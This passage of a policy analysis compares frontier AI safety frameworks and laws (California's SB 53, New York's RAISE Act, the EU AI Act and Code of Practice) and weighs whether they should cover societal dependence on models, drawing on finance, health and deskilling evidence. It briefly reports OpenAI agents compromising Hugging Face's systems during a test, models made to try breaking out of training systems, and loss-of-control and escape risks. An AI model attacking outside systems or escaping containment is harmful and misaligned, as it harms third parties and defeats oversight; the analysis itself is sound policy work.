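OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the training system, so that staff can find weaknesses first. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers.

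OpenAI would also like safety arguments to come earlier. Under the thresholds described above, a safety case mainly supports a decision about deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

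AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and made three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. On 12 October it addressed the wider industry in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI's main concern is that risks now appear earlier, during development, and that several practices for managing them have not kept up. It hopes to develop best practice with companies rather than impose requirements, and the results could later feed into formal standards.

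The US agencies' ten practices are also voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to give each agent only the access its task needs. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an organisation should also notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, even if those systems were only a route to another target, and share timelines and records with those dealing with the damage. Notification depends on monitoring, so this advice would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had noticed sooner what its agents were doing.

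According to National Law Review, the practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. British ministers plan to go further by amending a cybersecurity bill. The amendments would cover loss of control, AI-driven risk across essential services, and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Much of the detail is undecided.

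It is too early to tell how well any of these fixes work. OpenAI and AISI are describing changes to their own systems, and a few months without incidents would prove little because the models keep changing.

### Does this precedent extend to dependence?

The scope of security has already widened once. RAND's 2024 study concentrated on an asset that the developer owns. Misuse safeguards protect people whom a customer might harm, and the new rules for agents protect organisations like Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. A security framework can therefore protect more than the developer's own property.

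But the precedent doesn't show that frameworks should also cover dependence. OpenAI had to stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face, but to protect a hospital that depends on its model, it would have to keep providing a service, perhaps for years and at a loss. A duty to keep supplying a customer is much more demanding than the widely accepted duty not to break into someone's computers, and it usually comes from a contract or a specific law.

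The two situations also differ in who can prevent the harm. OpenAI ran the test and could have stopped it, while Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack from an OpenAI test. A hospital chooses its supplier and can keep a paper system ready, and it knows far better than the developer which of its services would fail without the model. This argument is weaker for patients, who did not choose the model and can't arrange a fallback. They are third parties in much the same position as the victims of an attack.

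The Forum's four features don't settle the matter either. An outage is instantaneous, and it could be severe if many essential services shared one model. But it may not meet the test of added risk, because hospitals also stop working properly when older software fails. That depends on how many services rely on the same model and what they could use instead.

A capability threshold can't measure either of those things, because it is triggered by what a model can do, while dependence comes from how people use it. A model with modest capabilities might never cross a threshold, even if thousands of clinics rely on it for triage.

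## Which threats do current frameworks and laws cover?

Company frameworks and the laws that govern them cover much the same threats: theft of the weights, a short list of catastrophic misuses and, in most cases, a model that escapes human control. None of the seven company frameworks compared below is known to list outages or other people's dependence on a model among the risks it manages. California's law also omits both. European Union law comes closest to including them, because it requires developers to look for risks beyond the ones it names.

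### Seven companies and four sets of rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the broadest comparison of company policies, and lists the threats that 12 companies covered in December 2025. At least four of the seven companies in the table have newer documents. For three companies, the table takes the named risks from the newer documents: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Anthropic's row still describes version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3 has replaced.

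In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Not listed" means the document doesn't name the threat among its risks, though the company may deal with it elsewhere, such as in customer contracts. "Remedy" means the document treats withholding or withdrawing a model as a safeguard. A question mark means published comparisons and summaries don't settle the point.

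| Document | Theft of weights | Tampering with weights | Misuse | The model's own actions | Outage | Withdrawal of service | Dependence of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Covered | ? | Weapons, cyberattacks | Automated AI research only | Not listed | Remedy | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Covered | ? | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | "Loss of control" | Not listed | Remedy | Not listed |
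| Google DeepMind | Covered | Covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Undermining human control | Not listed | Remedy | Not listed |
| Meta | Covered | ? | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | "Loss of Control" | Not listed | Remedy | Not listed |
| xAI | Covered | ? | Weapons, cyberattacks | "Loss of Control" | Not listed | Remedy | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Covered | ? | Weapons, cyberattacks | "Advanced Autonomy" | Not listed | Remedy | Not listed |
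| Amazon | Covered | ? | Weapons, cyberattacks | Automated AI research only | Not listed | Remedy | Not listed |
| California's SB 53 | Required: unauthorised "transfer" | Required: unauthorised "modification" | Required: "expert-level assistance" with weapons | Required: "evading the control" of developer or user | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| New York's RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California | As California | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
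| Illinois's SB 315 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required: "model theft" | Required in general terms | Required: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Required: loss of control | Arguable, and only for attacks | Remedy | Possible, if the developer identifies it |

Tampering is less clearly covered than theft. METR describes weight security as keeping unauthorised people away from the weights. Those access controls also make tampering harder, but a company still needs a way to detect changes to the weights. SB 53 is more explicit, because it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from both transfer and modification.

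All seven company frameworks mention withdrawing a model, but only as a step the company might take to keep the public safe. METR found that nine of the 12 policies it reviewed, including these seven, set conditions for halting deployment plans. Its list of nine common elements doesn't include giving customers notice or helping them move to another model. A sudden withdrawal is realistic. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

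Companies revise their lists of threats. According to METR, Meta's previous framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and version 2 adds loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, whereas its Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for the four risks named in the EU's Code: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Frontier Governance Framework's headings also use the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's "critical safety incident". OpenAI seems to have written it with both sets of rules in mind, which suggests that companies would soon change their frameworks if a law named dependence.

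### Why SB 53 excludes an ordinary outage

SB 53 requires large developers to manage "catastrophic risk", and its definition of that phrase determines most of what a framework must contain. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

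The word "doing" is enough to rule out an ordinary outage. When the servers fail, the model isn't doing anything.

Suppose a faulty update takes down a model that several banks use to approve payments, and shops lose $3 billion in sales over a weekend. The loss is three times the threshold, but lost sales might not count as damage to property. Even if a court counted them, the outage would still fail the test of cause, because the model did not attack anyone or escape anyone's control.

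The same outage, with the same effect on the shops, would meet the definition if another frontier model had caused it by attacking the data centre on its own initiative, provided the harm was large enough and of the right type. Silent degradation has the further problem that the harm is hard to trace to a single incident, for example if a model gets slightly worse at triage and 60 patients die over a year in 40 hospitals.

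The list of causes in SB 53 also leaves a gap in the law's coverage of misuse. The law covers a cyberattack when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover an attack on a power grid if a criminal directs the model through each step. Every company in the table treats help with cyberattacks as a risk to manage.

There are good reasons for a closed list. A developer can test before release whether a model helps people make weapons, but it can't test how many hospitals will rely on the model two years later. Fines also work better when a company can tell in advance what the law requires. Without a list of causes, a developer might have to plan for any disaster in which its model played some part, such as the collapse of a bridge whose engineer had used the model for calculations.

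But the law's harm threshold already excludes nearly all outages, so adding a fourth cause covering the sudden loss of a model that essential services run on would bring few more events under the law. The main difficulty would be deciding what the developer had to do about those events.

SB 53 allows a company to include outages in its framework but gives it a reason not to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to keep its service running for hospitals could be fined if it failed to do so, a risk that a competitor could avoid by not making the promise.

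### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of serious harm, but amendments in 2026 brought its text close to that of California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. These audits make a framework's promises more credible, but they don't cover threats that the framework leaves out.

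### What counts as a systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act uses a broader idea than catastrophe. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
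- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build on its model to the people they serve.

This definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or limit the causes to a fixed list. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but don't create duties of their own, mention "disruptions of critical sectors" among the effects lawmakers had in mind.

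A Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific steps. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those who sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. Of the seven companies in the table, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

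- **Weapons:** The model makes it easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control:** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

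Signatories to the Code must also look for other systemic risks. They first list the risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw on what they know about their own and similar models, on serious incidents and near misses, and on information from the AI Office. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. A sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code has the same structure, with four fixed categories and a separate step for identifying others.

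### Could dependence enter through that procedure?

Suppose emergency call centres in ten EU countries use the same AI model to translate calls and sort them by urgency. The model goes down for a day, and ambulances arrive late.

The risk would clearly belong on the first list because it threatens public health. It also affects many people and spreads through the value chain, since one developer's failure affects callers to services in ten countries. The Code lists further characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as harm that grows with a model's reach, happens fast or sets off further failures, and the harm from an outage could do all three.

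It is unclear whether the risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A developer could argue that it isn't, because servers fail whether they run a frontier model or a payroll program, and call centres have had computer failures for decades.

But call centres would not have handed this work to a weaker model, because it couldn't have done the job, so their dependence results from the model's high capability. A very strict reading of "specific" would also exclude some of the Code's own four risks, since people used less capable software for hacking and propaganda long before frontier models existed. A more plausible reading is that advanced capabilities must add substantially to the risk. The call centres' dependence would then qualify, but that of a company using a frontier model for simple data entry would not.

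If the developer accepted the risk as systemic, it would have to define tiers for it. The Code's Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" but lets developers add "other suitable metrics". Each tier must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. A tier could combine the two types of measure, for instance by applying when a model can sort emergency calls without human help and more than 20 emergency services use it for that. Capability tests alone can't measure dependence, and a combined tier would partly solve this if the developer knew who its users were. It might not know, because many customers reach a model through another company's product.

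The Code's remedies are less suited to dependence on AI. If a systemic risk is unacceptable, the signatory must act, which can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Those steps make sense for a model that helps people build weapons, but withdrawing a model that call centres can't do without would cause the harm the developer had identified. The developer would need to act earlier, for example by refusing to supply emergency services that have no fallback.

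Developers could therefore add dependence to their frameworks under the Code without any change to the law, but only if they were willing to identify the risk or the AI Office pressed them to. They have little commercial reason to volunteer, because each new systemic risk brings more analysis and paperwork. When SaferAI assessed companies' frameworks, most scored near zero for identifying unknown risks, which suggests that few were searching widely at the time.

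### Protecting the model and its buildings

Article 55(1)(d) of the Act also directly requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". Read on its own, this could cover sabotage that damages a data centre and takes the model offline.

The explanatory text focuses mostly on confidentiality. Under one recital, developers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, attempts to bypass safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. The Code narrows the aim further, to risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access or theft. A signatory could therefore protect its data centre well against spies while doing little to keep the service available after a fire. Because the duty concerns cybersecurity, it probably also excludes floods and ordinary power cuts.

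The EU's reporting rules are broader than its security rules. The Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or to "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Signatories to the Code must report such a disruption within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten. If an outage counts as a malfunction, the developer would have to report a death in the call-centre example to the AI Office, but California's law would not require a report.

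The infrastructure part of that rule is hard to meet because the disruption must be "irreversible". Power and payment systems usually recover, so a week-long failure might not qualify unless it also killed someone, badly damaged property or met one of the Act's other criteria. Even so, reports of deaths could give European officials a record of the harm outages cause, and the Code requires signatories to use information on serious incidents when they next look for systemic risks.

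### What the outside assessments reward

Two assessments cover the same 12 companies: the seven in the table plus Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. Neither directly tests whether a framework covers the right threats.

METR recorded which of nine elements each of 12 policies contained, but didn't score the policies. All 12 had safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven, all but Naver's, had measures to secure the model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. METR also lists the threats in each policy, but the number of threats doesn't affect whether a policy is counted as having any of the nine elements.

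*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company can score slightly higher on these criteria by covering more risks. The criteria on identifying risks assess both how a company classifies known risks and whether it looks for unknown ones, and the median score for this group was 16%. Adding outages to its list of risks might raise a company's score, but stating its existing promises precisely would raise it far more. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because terms such as "severe" had no measurable meaning.

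The scores only loosely reflect how many kinds of harm a framework covers. Cohere's framework scored lowest even though it includes some everyday harms that the largest developers' frameworks leave out, such as insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. It may have deserved that score for other reasons. NVIDIA's framework also covers more than catastrophes, since it includes unlawful discrimination at scale.

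SaferAI's researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best current practice on every criterion. This is useful evidence that companies could do better without inventing anything. But this "peer ceiling" is based entirely on what at least one company already promises, so it can't show whether every company overlooks the same threat.

The scores are limited because they rely on written commitments and mainly measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Scoring also involves judgement. Frameworks change quickly, so these figures describe late 2025 better than late 2026.

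### Proposals that keep the same list

Proposed US federal laws mostly repeat the familiar threats. Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evaded its developer's controls, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. These thresholds and causes closely follow those in SB 53. The bill would also override some state laws, so a narrow federal list of threats could replace whatever the states had added.

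Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for governing frontier AI on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the catastrophic risks it covers are cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape their test environments. Cantwell also wants new AI tools to defend critical infrastructure against attackers.

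Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had proposed five areas in August: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and autonomy. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, regulators could add areas but never remove one. Dependence would be hard to add, because each area needs thresholds "expressed in terms of model behavior or evaluation results", and the number of hospitals that rely on a model is neither. The EU's Code is more flexible because it allows "other suitable metrics".

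These documents draw on one another, so they are not independent support for the same list. SaferAI's researchers point out that legislation uses company frameworks as a source and point of reference. OpenAI's newer framework then adopted the EU's four risks, and Anthropic's bill borrows from California. The agreement shows that the list is workable and acceptable to companies, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone considered including dependence and decided against it.

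Some government plans are too vague to compare. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the standards it used to review new models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that month, centred on measures such as internal and external auditors.

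California may widen its law. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Lawmakers could choose to include deaths caused by outages in the expanded reporting, but an emergency shutdown would itself interrupt every service that ran on the model.

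### The November proposal and the military exception

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in Washington in November, is a short, three-part proposal for federal oversight. The text does not name an author or any politician, agency or organisation behind it.

The government would first create a scale of AI hazard levels and specify the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that laboratories follow. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish it within six months.

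Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. Their work would be "strictly focused on national security" and exclude business decisions. A developer could well argue that choosing how many spare servers to run, or when to retire a model, is a business decision. In that case, the examiners might have no authority over those choices, even if hospitals could lose service because of them.

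The last part of the proposal covers AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions, and asks for more than protection from theft and misuse. Such AI would have to meet rigorous "safety and reliability standards" based on those for existing weapons systems. It would undergo risk assessments and independent tests before use, and contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

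The proposal adopts part of the broad conception, but only for the military. It treats harm to soldiers from a system that fails at the wrong moment as a matter for security policy, even if nobody has stolen or misused the system. Patients can be harmed by such failures too. The military differs in that it can write strict terms into its contracts and an enemy will try to make its systems fail. Those differences might justify stricter standards for a weapon than for a hospital's triage system, but they don't explain why a security framework should require reliability only for the weapon.

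## How dependent is society on frontier AI?

The case for covering dependence in a security framework is stronger if essential services would fail without a frontier model. Surveys show that many organisations use AI and that some rely on it for important work, but they contain little information about which services would stop without it. The most detailed figures come from British finance. For hospitals, power companies and public offices, the evidence is mostly individual examples.

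### What adoption figures count

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Adoption is much higher in UK finance, where 86% of firms that answered a 2026 survey used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Individuals have taken up AI quickly too. By July 2025, about 700 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT each week, and more than 70% of their messages were unrelated to work, according to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

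All of these figures measure use, so they don't show how much an organisation depends on AI. A bank counts as a user whether one team summarises its meetings with a chatbot or the bank couldn't approve a loan without a model. "AI" also covers much more than frontier models. Eurostat includes speech recognition and older kinds of machine learning, which a company can often run on its own computers without a frontier developer.

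Spending isn't a good guide to dependence either. In a worldwide survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 53% of the financial companies that responded spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in generative AI and agents. A small bill might mean that AI hardly matters to the firm, or that it is cheap and built into everything, like email.

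### Finance: plenty of reliance, little autonomy

The best evidence on an essential service is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in a series it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies. 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full version. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe those firms, not the whole sector, and that comparisons with 2024 are uncertain because the respondents and questions changed.

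Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. The figures DIGIT reports show how much those agents may do:

- 80% of firms used agents to support decisions that people make.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules.
- 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

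Most agents help staff with office work or coding. Only 16% of firms had agents that communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% had or planned agents for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

The 2% figure is weak evidence about dependence, though it is reassuring about loss of control. A model that only advises can still be essential if people can't do the work without its advice. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 fraud alerts a day. A model ranks them and sets most aside, and 20 analysts, who can each check 100 alerts a day, review the rest. A human makes every decision to block a payment, but without the model the analysts could review only 2,000 of the 10,000 alerts.

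Other findings suggest that firms now rely on outside AI for important work. Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, or especially important to the business, suppliers' share rose from 35% to 53%. Some of these systems may be specialised products, such as credit-scoring models, so the figures don't measure reliance on frontier developers specifically. But generative AI, the broad category that includes frontier models, now makes up 56% of reported systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the closest comparable category, foundation models, at 17% of uses.

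Firms have done more to write AI policies than to prepare for AI failures. Although 94% had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. A bank may receive compensation under a contract after a failure, but it would still need another way to review fraud alerts in the meantime. The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, which left staff with no clear way to raise problems, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

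A few large firms account for much of this reliance. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI had 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones. Regulators could therefore learn about most of the highly material systems in the survey by asking only these ten firms how they would cope without each one.

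### Other essential services

In the other sectors, the AI that matters most to safety is often a specialised model, while frontier models mostly help with paperwork and code. The table gives typical examples.

| Sector | Example | Kind of model | What it does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded visit | Often a general-purpose language model | Drafts text for the doctor to check | The doctor writes the notes |
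| Health | Software that marks possible growths during a bowel examination | Specialised | Advises the doctor | The doctor looks unaided |
| Energy | Forecasts of electricity demand, wind and sunshine | Specialised | Advises operators and feeds other software | Older forecasting methods |
| Energy | Document search at a nuclear plant | Language model run at the plant | Finds and summarises records | Staff search by hand |
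| Public administration | Office assistants | Frontier | Drafts and summarises | Staff write and read for themselves |
| Software | Coding assistants and agents | Frontier | Writes, tests and changes code | Programmers do the work, more slowly or less well |

**Health.** The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, nearly all of them specialised and most of them for medical imaging. General-purpose models have entered medicine mainly through note-taking software. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney et al., 2025) studied a year of its use at a large medical group in California. Doctors used it in about 2.5 million visits and saved nearly 16,000 hours of writing.

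The time saved averages less than 25 seconds a visit, so if the software failed, most clinics could presumably carry on with slightly longer days. Some doctors save much more than the average, and a clinic that used the saved time to book extra patients would have less slack. Even so, clinics seem to rely on the software without depending on it. A hospital that used a model to decide which emergency patients to see first, as in the invented hospital network, would depend on it.

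**Energy.** *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the US power grid, but the claim is about AI in general, not frontier models. The systems that balance electricity supply and demand from second to second are mostly conventional control software. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, uses generative AI to search technical documents, not to run the reactor. The model runs on computers at the plant, so an outage at its developer wouldn't stop it. Losing the model would slow maintenance and paperwork long before it affected the electricity supply.

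Official records may miss some of the AI in these sectors. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or documentation, for instance to find the cause of a fault or write a small program. A grid operator could truthfully report that no frontier model has a role in its control room even though its engineers consult one on their phones.

**Public administration.** In a 2023 survey by the UK's National Audit Office, 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each. Use has grown since. In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI office assistant for three months, and by their own estimates it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. An office that lost this time could still pay benefits.

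An AI-assisted cyberattack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions interrupted benefit payments, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England*. The attackers were the ones using AI, so this is evidence that people depend on the department's computers, but not that the department depended on AI.

**Software.** Programmers have adopted frontier models more fully than people in most other professions. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, and about half of the professional developers used them daily. If programmers lose access to a coding model, the software it has already written, such as a hospital's booking system, keeps running. The danger is that the software breaks before access returns and nobody on the team understands the code well enough to repair it.

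### How concentrated is supply?

According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the UK financial firms' reported relationships for cloud and computing services, and the three largest suppliers of models through an API accounted for 54% of those for models. In the 2024 survey, the figures were 73% and 44%. The supply of both seems to have become more concentrated, though the change in respondents could explain some of the difference.

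A share of relationships doesn't measure how much work each model does, because a bank that runs everything on one model and keeps a second as a backup has two relationships that count equally. The 54% is also the combined share of three companies, so one company's failure would remove more than half of the supply only if that company held nearly all of the 54%. However, two competing models may run on the same cloud, and switching between them then gives no protection if the cloud fails. The survey's two percentages don't show how often competing models share a cloud.

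How easily a firm can replace its supplier matters more than market share. Lewis Silkin reports that firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but that only a minority had tested their exit plans. This is the survey's closest evidence of dependence, but it concerns the cloud, which banks relied on for ordinary computing long before they had frontier models. The Bank of England drew a similar lesson from recent outages at Microsoft and Google, warning financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

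A panel of AI experts at the Bank expects the problem to grow. According to Börsen-Zeitung, the panel thinks the ability to replace suppliers will probably lag behind the spread of AI, partly because computing power and skilled staff are scarce. The panel includes employees of Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud services and have little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for customers to leave. The warning therefore deserves some weight, although it is only a forecast.

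A firm can also lose the model it tested while keeping the same supplier. Members of the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA run, said that suppliers often change their AI at short notice and that firms have little control over this (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also said that firms may not be able to see how a model works or when its performance changes.

Governments have begun to describe the same concentration as a national problem. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said other countries are developing much of the technology that will shape British public services and security. Narayan was concerned about whether the state can control that technology. Using a British supplier might ease that concern, but the supplier's servers could still fail.

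### Losing the skill to manage without it

A manual fallback can also fail because the remaining staff have lost the skill to use it. The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, the 19 experienced doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

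Before the doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they started using it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. In 1,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to have access to AI, so the result could also reflect something other than skill loss that changed at the same time. The centres did far more examinations in the second period, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture.

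The examinations with AI give another reason for caution, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%. In randomised trials, such software usually raises detection. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024), which combined 44 trials, found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If detection in Poland fell even while the AI was on, a change in patients or workload probably explains at least part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could get used to paying less attention quite quickly.

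The Polish software was a specialised detector, so the study is evidence about how people respond to help, not about frontier models. The best experiments on frontier models involve programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50% on a test afterwards, while the other group scored 67%. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

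The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a team most needs when its assistant is unavailable. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. But the experiment measured what people learned in about an hour, not what experienced programmers forget over years. Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code. That may be because asking questions helps people learn, or because more motivated engineers ask more questions.

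Other results are less worrying. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), one group of programmers added a feature to a program, some with AI and some without. Different programmers then developed the code further without AI. Most of the 151 participants were professionals. Whether AI had helped write the original code made no significant difference to the second group's speed or the quality of its work. So AI-assisted code need not be harder for people to take over, at least when the program is small and its author is competent.

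In the randomised trial reported in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. On that evidence, losing the tools would not have slowed them down, and a survey of how much they needed AI would have overstated their dependence on it.

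By early 2026 that result looked out of date. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, its estimates pointed to a speed-up, but it did not trust them because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Their reluctance doesn't show that they were unable to work without it, and most had learned to program before such tools existed. But people who avoid practising a skill are likely to get worse at it, and the decline is harder to measure if they also refuse to join experiments.

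### How long could a service last?

UK financial firms have to set impact tolerances, but there seem to be no published sector-wide figures on how soon fallbacks could start or how long they could last. Plans for leaving a supplier should show how long replacing it would take, but most firms haven't tested those plans.

The bank with 10,000 fraud alerts a day shows why it matters how long a fallback can last. Its fallback starts at once, because the 20 analysts are already at their desks. But they can review only 2,000 alerts a day, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a day. If the bank can tolerate a backlog of 20,000, the time it can last is:

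tolerable backlog ÷ (alerts per day − alerts reviewed per day) = 20,000 ÷ 8,000 = 2.5 days

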